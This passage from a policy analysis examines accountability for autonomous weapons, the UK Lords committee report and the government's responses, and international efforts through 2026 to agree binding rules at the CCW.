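Hinds said that in most legal systems a person is criminally responsible only if they had the required intent. If a weapon that keeps learning finds an unforeseen way of completing its task and kills civilians, neither the commander nor the developers will have intended this. The weapon may not even have malfunctioned, because it may have been optimising as designed. Blaming "the programmer" is also difficult, since many people write the code and each may see only a small part of it. An enemy might also have fed the weapon false signals.

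Lubell thought that people had made accountability seem harder than it is. An AWS is a tool, he said, so investigators should treat it like any other weapon:

1. They find out whether the commander misused it, for example by deliberately harming civilians or ignoring the operating instructions. If so, the commander is responsible.
2. If the commander used it properly, they look for an ordinary fault, which could be as simple as a loose wire.
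3. If there is none, they examine the software for a design error or a situation that it had never met, and try to correct the problem.
4. If they still cannot explain what happened, the armed forces withdraw the weapon. Anyone who knowingly keeps using it is accountable for that.

The state also remains responsible under international law whether or not anyone finds an individual to blame.

This procedure would deal with many accidents and is a good answer to the claim that AWS make accountability impossible. But it does not solve Hinds's hardest case, in which nobody is criminally responsible for the first unexplained killing. That can happen with an ordinary weapon too, though less often if investigators can usually explain the failure. Lubell's last step, withdrawing a weapon that nobody can explain after it has gone wrong, is close to the ICRC's first ban, which would keep such a weapon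 from entering service.

Hinds mentioned another possible solution, which she attributed to SIPRI researchers. States could decide in advance that particular people will be responsible for what an AWS does, even if nobody can show that they intended it. She left open whether this would be fair or whether soldiers would accept it. The ICRC has not developed the argument much since, and its 2025 paper expressly excludes accountability and ethics.

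### Human control and the government's answers

The committee's recommendations concentrated on human control. The government appeared to accept most of them when it replied in February 2024.

| Subject | Committee | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Human control (10, 11) | Hard to define, but essential at every stage, particularly in selecting and attacking targets | Committed to it, with a type and timing that depend on context |
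| Training (12) | Operators must understand a system's limits and be able to override it | Agreed, though operators will need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Compliance with IHL (20, 21) | Ministers must demonstrate that there is enough human control | Agreed that weapons must comply, and listed checks before, during and after use |
| Weapons reviews (22) | Ministers must show Parliament that reviews work for systems that keep learning, and set thresholds for new reviews | Said that reviews must adapt, and that material changes would call for a new one |
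| Accountability (23, 24) | Nobody can transfer it to a machine, so AI-enabled AWS need meaningful human control | Entirely agreed, and relied on the existing chain of command and safety rules |

There was less agreement than the table suggests. The UK Government uses "human involvement" to mean the many points in a system's life at which qualified people influence or limit what it does. Some of these people work far from the battlefield, and an engineer who sets a limit during design counts as contributing to human control. This is partly reasonable, since good design and testing prevent many accidents. But the ministry could still say that a weapon was under human control when it struck with nobody watching it. The ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene during the attack itself.

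The government said, for example, that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. The ICRC would broadly agree about the sea, but in a city it would rule out AWS wherever civilians are present. The government would only expect more human involvement there, and it did not say how much.

Lubell considered "context-appropriate human involvement" the correct phrase but wanted to know what it meant in practice. He could list 20 contexts in which it might mean something different, including software that detects objects in images, a commander deploying a weapon, and a swarm. The committee also accepted that the right level of control varies. According to UK Parliament's summary, it depends on the system's design, the mission and the circumstances of use. The committee still wanted the ministry to set a minimum level, difficult as that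 would be, but the government's response did not include one.

How to review learning systems under Article 36 was also unresolved. The government recognised that software that changes its own behaviour is a problem for reviewers, and said it was working on this with experts and allies. It referred to material changes, but otherwise did not set the thresholds the committee had requested. The ICRC is stricter, and says states must conduct a new review whenever machine learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. Taken literally, this would practically rule out a weapon whose targeting changes during an attack, because no lawyer could review it in time. Developers would have to freeze the targeting software between reviews.

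When the Lords debated the response in April 2024, Lord Clement-Jones said that deploying autonomous systems still raised questions about accountability (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Ministers had promised more detail in internal rules called "Dependable AI in Defence", which would turn the ministry's ethical principles into procedures and assign responsibilities. They promised these rules for "early 2024" in one paragraph of the response and "shortly" in another. The ministry published them that November, after the change of government, as Joint Service Publication 936. The rules are departmental policy, so ministers can revise them without asking Parliament.

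## A new treaty or the existing law

Hinds accepted that existing IHL covers AWS. She told the committee that it already limits how armed forces can use them and would prohibit some types, including any that are inherently indiscriminate. She wanted a treaty because states still disagreed about which limits follow from the rules they all accept, after nearly ten years of discussing AWS under the CCW.

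### Why the ICRC wants new rules

One government might think the duty to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful means somebody has to watch an AWS until the attack is over. Another might think thorough testing and a self-destruct timer are enough. Both could say in good faith that they comply with IHL, so a civilian's safety would depend on which government's weapon was used.

Hinds was wary of trying to fix this by having states write down what existing law means for AWS. If all states have to agree on the wording, those with the loosest interpretation can hold out until the others give in, and the result may protect people less than the original rule did. The ICRC therefore wanted something "specific, shared and codified".

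However, a treaty that needs every state's agreement has the same problem. A weak restatement of existing law might do more damage than a weak treaty, because states could cite it as the agreed meaning of rules that already bind them. But Hinds's argument works best if willing states can adopt strong rules without waiting for reluctant ones.

Hinds gave two precedents when Lord Browne asked about international talks. One was the CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons, among the first bans on using a particular weapon against people, and so a model for the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS. The other was the CCW protocol on mines and booby traps. States amended it, and she said it ultimately led to a separate convention banning anti-personnel mines. Not every state has joined that convention, but Hinds said this did not make it ineffective. She admitted she could not explain why states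 had acted faster on these weapons than on AWS.

Lubell said it is much harder to ban weapons that armed forces consider especially useful than weapons that people find utterly abhorrent, such as poison gas. Because AWS are useful, he expected states to accept, at most, limits on particular uses.

The laser precedent also weakens with time. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, ICRC (2026) stressed that states had banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. Yet nine months earlier, in a paper for a CCW meeting, ICRC (2025) had already described the "increasing use" of AWS on the battlefield. Mines are a closer comparison, since armies had used them for decades before the ban. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Evidently, a treaty can change what states do in peacetime but lose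 members when the threat of war grows.

### Gaps, generalities and Russia

The first of Lubell's two objections to a treaty was that asking for new law admits to a gap in the existing law. Lord Browne was not persuaded. He said that those who wanted to exploit gaps in the law already knew where to find them. He compared AWS with online safety, on which Parliament was about to spend months catching up with risks it had ignored when the technology arrived.

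The ICRC concedes more about the limits of existing law with some proposed rules than with others. States could present a duty to supervise AWS as a clarification of the law, so asking for it doesn't concede a gap. The ban on anti-personnel AWS is harder to present that way, because its ethical basis would apply even to a weapon that complied with IHL. Asking for that ban implies that existing law might allow some of these weapons.

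The British government agreed with Lubell and went further. In a submission to the UN, it acknowledged that some states and campaigners think AWS will bring something to the battlefield that IHL does not cover, but it believed there was "no gap". This does not really answer Hinds, who had agreed that the law applies but was worried that governments read it differently.

Lubell's second objection was that a treaty would be too general to help. Even if the draft articles recently put forward by the UK, the US and others became law, he said, they would be no more specific than phrases such as "context-appropriate human involvement". He thought IHL already contained the same broad principles, and that states should spend their time on detailed guidance. Murray agreed, and suggested that states might write some of this guidance internationally.

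The ICRC's own proposals are more specific than this. Under a rule that keeps AWS away from civilians, for example, a commander would know fairly clearly where not to use them. But Lubell was predicting what states would agree to, and the drafts from Geneva so far support his prediction. In 2025, Article 36 described the drafts' aim as ensuring "appropriate human judgement and control", and noted that they contained no ban on anti-personnel AWS.

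If each country writes its own guidance, the differences in interpretation that worried Hinds will reappear in the manuals, a weakness that Lubell did not address. States probably need both guidance and shared rules, but it is hard to judge whether a treaty is worth the years needed to negotiate it.

Lord Hamilton objected that Vladimir Putin did not seem to worry about treaties, so in a war with Russia British troops would face illegal weapons and have nothing to match them. Hinds replied that IHL does not depend on reciprocity, and that the UK follows it, whatever the enemy does, because of the standard it wants to set. She added that a majority of states at the CCW talks two weeks earlier had favoured a treaty, so support was not limited to a few Western countries.

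She also said that a treaty can eventually affect states that never sign it, through customary international law. A practice becomes binding on states generally once enough of them follow it in the belief that the law requires it. This has happened with other parts of IHL, but it would be slow here. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can usually claim an exemption, and it is hard to establish a general practice if the main military powers do the opposite.

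Neither reply deals with the soldier at a disadvantage. Hinds could have pointed out that the ICRC's plan would let the UK keep its automatic air defences and use AWS against military equipment away from civilians. Hamilton was wrong to suggest that British forces would have nothing. But they would have to give up anti-personnel AWS and most uses in towns, even if Russia did not. Hamilton's concern has become less hypothetical. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says that in July 2026 Ukraine reported Russia's use of an AI-guided drone for the first time. The drone hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia.

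### Recommendation 25 and the government's answer

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal AWS (recommendation 25, paragraph 204 of its report). It wanted the UK to lead the effort to reach an international consensus on the criteria a system must meet to comply with IHL.

The recommendation accepted Hinds's view that states disagree about what the law requires, but adopted only part of her remedy. It does not specify whether the "instrument" should be a treaty or a non-binding political declaration. The instrument would prohibit only systems that fail to comply with IHL, which armed forces are already forbidden to use, so the new element would be the agreed criteria.

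In paragraph 27 of its response, the government called IHL an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and named the GGE as the best forum for negotiations. It did not expressly accept or reject the call for a swift agreement. In paragraph 28 it listed what the UK had done instead:

- In March 2023 it co-sponsored the draft articles that Lubell discussed, which included measures to prevent AWS that by their nature cannot comply with IHL.
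- In May 2023 it joined 51 other states in a statement that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons.
- It proposed that the GGE write an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to AWS, together with agreed best practice.
- In November 2023 it joined the consensus on a new mandate for the GGE.

The third item is the kind of restatement Hinds had warned against. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is sufficient, because a government would have little reason to propose an authoritative explanation of rules that everyone already understood the same way. The UK Government seems to have accepted that the law needed explaining, but not that the explanation had to be legally binding.

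When the Lords debated the response on 19 April 2024, Lord Clement-Jones raised the question of a treaty by 2026. The Earl of Minto made the same argument from existing international humanitarian law that he made against a definition.

### The 2026 deadline

Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, traces the 2026 deadline to the New Agenda for Peace of 2023, in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a binding agreement by then. That October, in the UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President*, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders to start negotiations and finish them by 2026. They gave much the same reason as Hinds had, that without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how general rules apply.

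The GGE's new mandate was much more modest. States asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting possible contents without deciding whether they would become law. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the GGE would meet for ten days a year and was encouraged to finish before the end of 2025. Reaching Critical Will argued that after more than ten years of talks, anything less than a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument was not meaningful progress.

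The group did produce a text. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, said that it was ready for formal negotiations. The ICRC, which agreed with them, counted 39, because three were observers rather than full parties to the CCW. By this time the ICRC was asking states to begin negotiating in 2026, which had been the deadline for finishing a treaty.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (UN, 2026). A month earlier, the ICRC had said in a working paper that the draft's elements captured much of the discussion and fulfilled the group's mandate, but that a binding instrument would need several critical additions (ICRC, 2026). France considered the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, called it heavily watered down.

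Meanwhile, states were voting on AWS each year at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records the First Committee's vote of 6 November 2025. The committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. A year later, according to the Guardian's report, 163 states voted that they were ready to launch negotiations.

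These majorities are larger than the support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). About 30 governments therefore seem willing to vote for talks without committing to a binding result. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige them to go any further.

### The UK under Labour

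Labour's election in July 2024 changed the government's tone more than its policy. That September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that countries were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules", and promised that the UK would lead again. When a parliamentarian asked a month later whether ministers supported a treaty on AWS, Lord Coaker, a defence minister, answered that the UK would work "constructively and proactively" to fulfil the GGE's mandate, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons* (2024). The previous government had accepted that mandate.

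In May 2025, at UN discussions in New York, the UK helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the international community's "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, believed the statement's real purpose was to stop states from taking the subject away from Geneva, where the CCW meets. Four months later, the UK did not join the 42 states that wanted negotiations in Geneva. Article 36 found this hard to reconcile with the UK's enthusiasm for the CCW.

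The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty defended the preference for the CCW in November 2025, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament. He said the CCW's conclusions would have the most meaningful impact because it is inclusive, expert and based on consensus. This reasonably answers Lord Hamilton's problem, because only a forum that includes Russia can produce rules that Russia has accepted. Ministers could also point out in 2025 that the GGE still had a year of work left.

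On 22 October 2026, after the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had finished, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate. They proposed 25 days of talks in Geneva in 2027, over three sessions, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. France, Germany and Italy supported this, but the UK did not. The proposal would have kept the talks in the UK's preferred forum, so the government appears to be reluctant about binding rules, and not only about discussing them elsewhere.

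### The review conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which reviews how the convention is working and can decide whether to start new negotiations. In August, Guterres and Spoljaric had said the conference offered "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The US, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable for a treaty, and any one of them could block it because the CCW works by consensus.

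Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of the week. It began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 then won the support of a clear majority, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The wording got weaker as the majority tried to bring Russia and the US on board:

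1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It would mainly specify and codify existing IHL, with further rules "where appropriate".
3. During the night this became a protocol, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
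4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
5. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the first had gone and "elaborate" had replaced the second.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Løvold is an advocate and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the Associated Press described the same result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), reporting that the parties had made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

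The outcome is more disappointing than encouraging for the ICRC. The declared aim is now an instrument, which goes further than the GGE's mandate to list elements of one, and a binding protocol is still possible. But the parties have not promised to prohibit or restrict anything, and Russia and the US keep their vetoes through 2028 and beyond. Lubell told the House of Lords committee in 2023 that the CCW was not particularly likely to produce a new binding instrument, and he has been right so far. The drafts that would mostly have codified existing law also came close to the diluted restatement that Hinds feared.

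Willing states could still negotiate elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines, and Løvold argues that they now have to. A treaty made that way could be much stricter, because no opponent could veto it, but it would probably begin without Russia, the US or Israel. Its influence on them would then depend on whether Hinds is right that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it.

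Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric took the ICRC's case to the UN Security Council. Her message was that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). The UK has so far resisted moving the talks away from Geneva and would have to decide whether to join any that began elsewhere.
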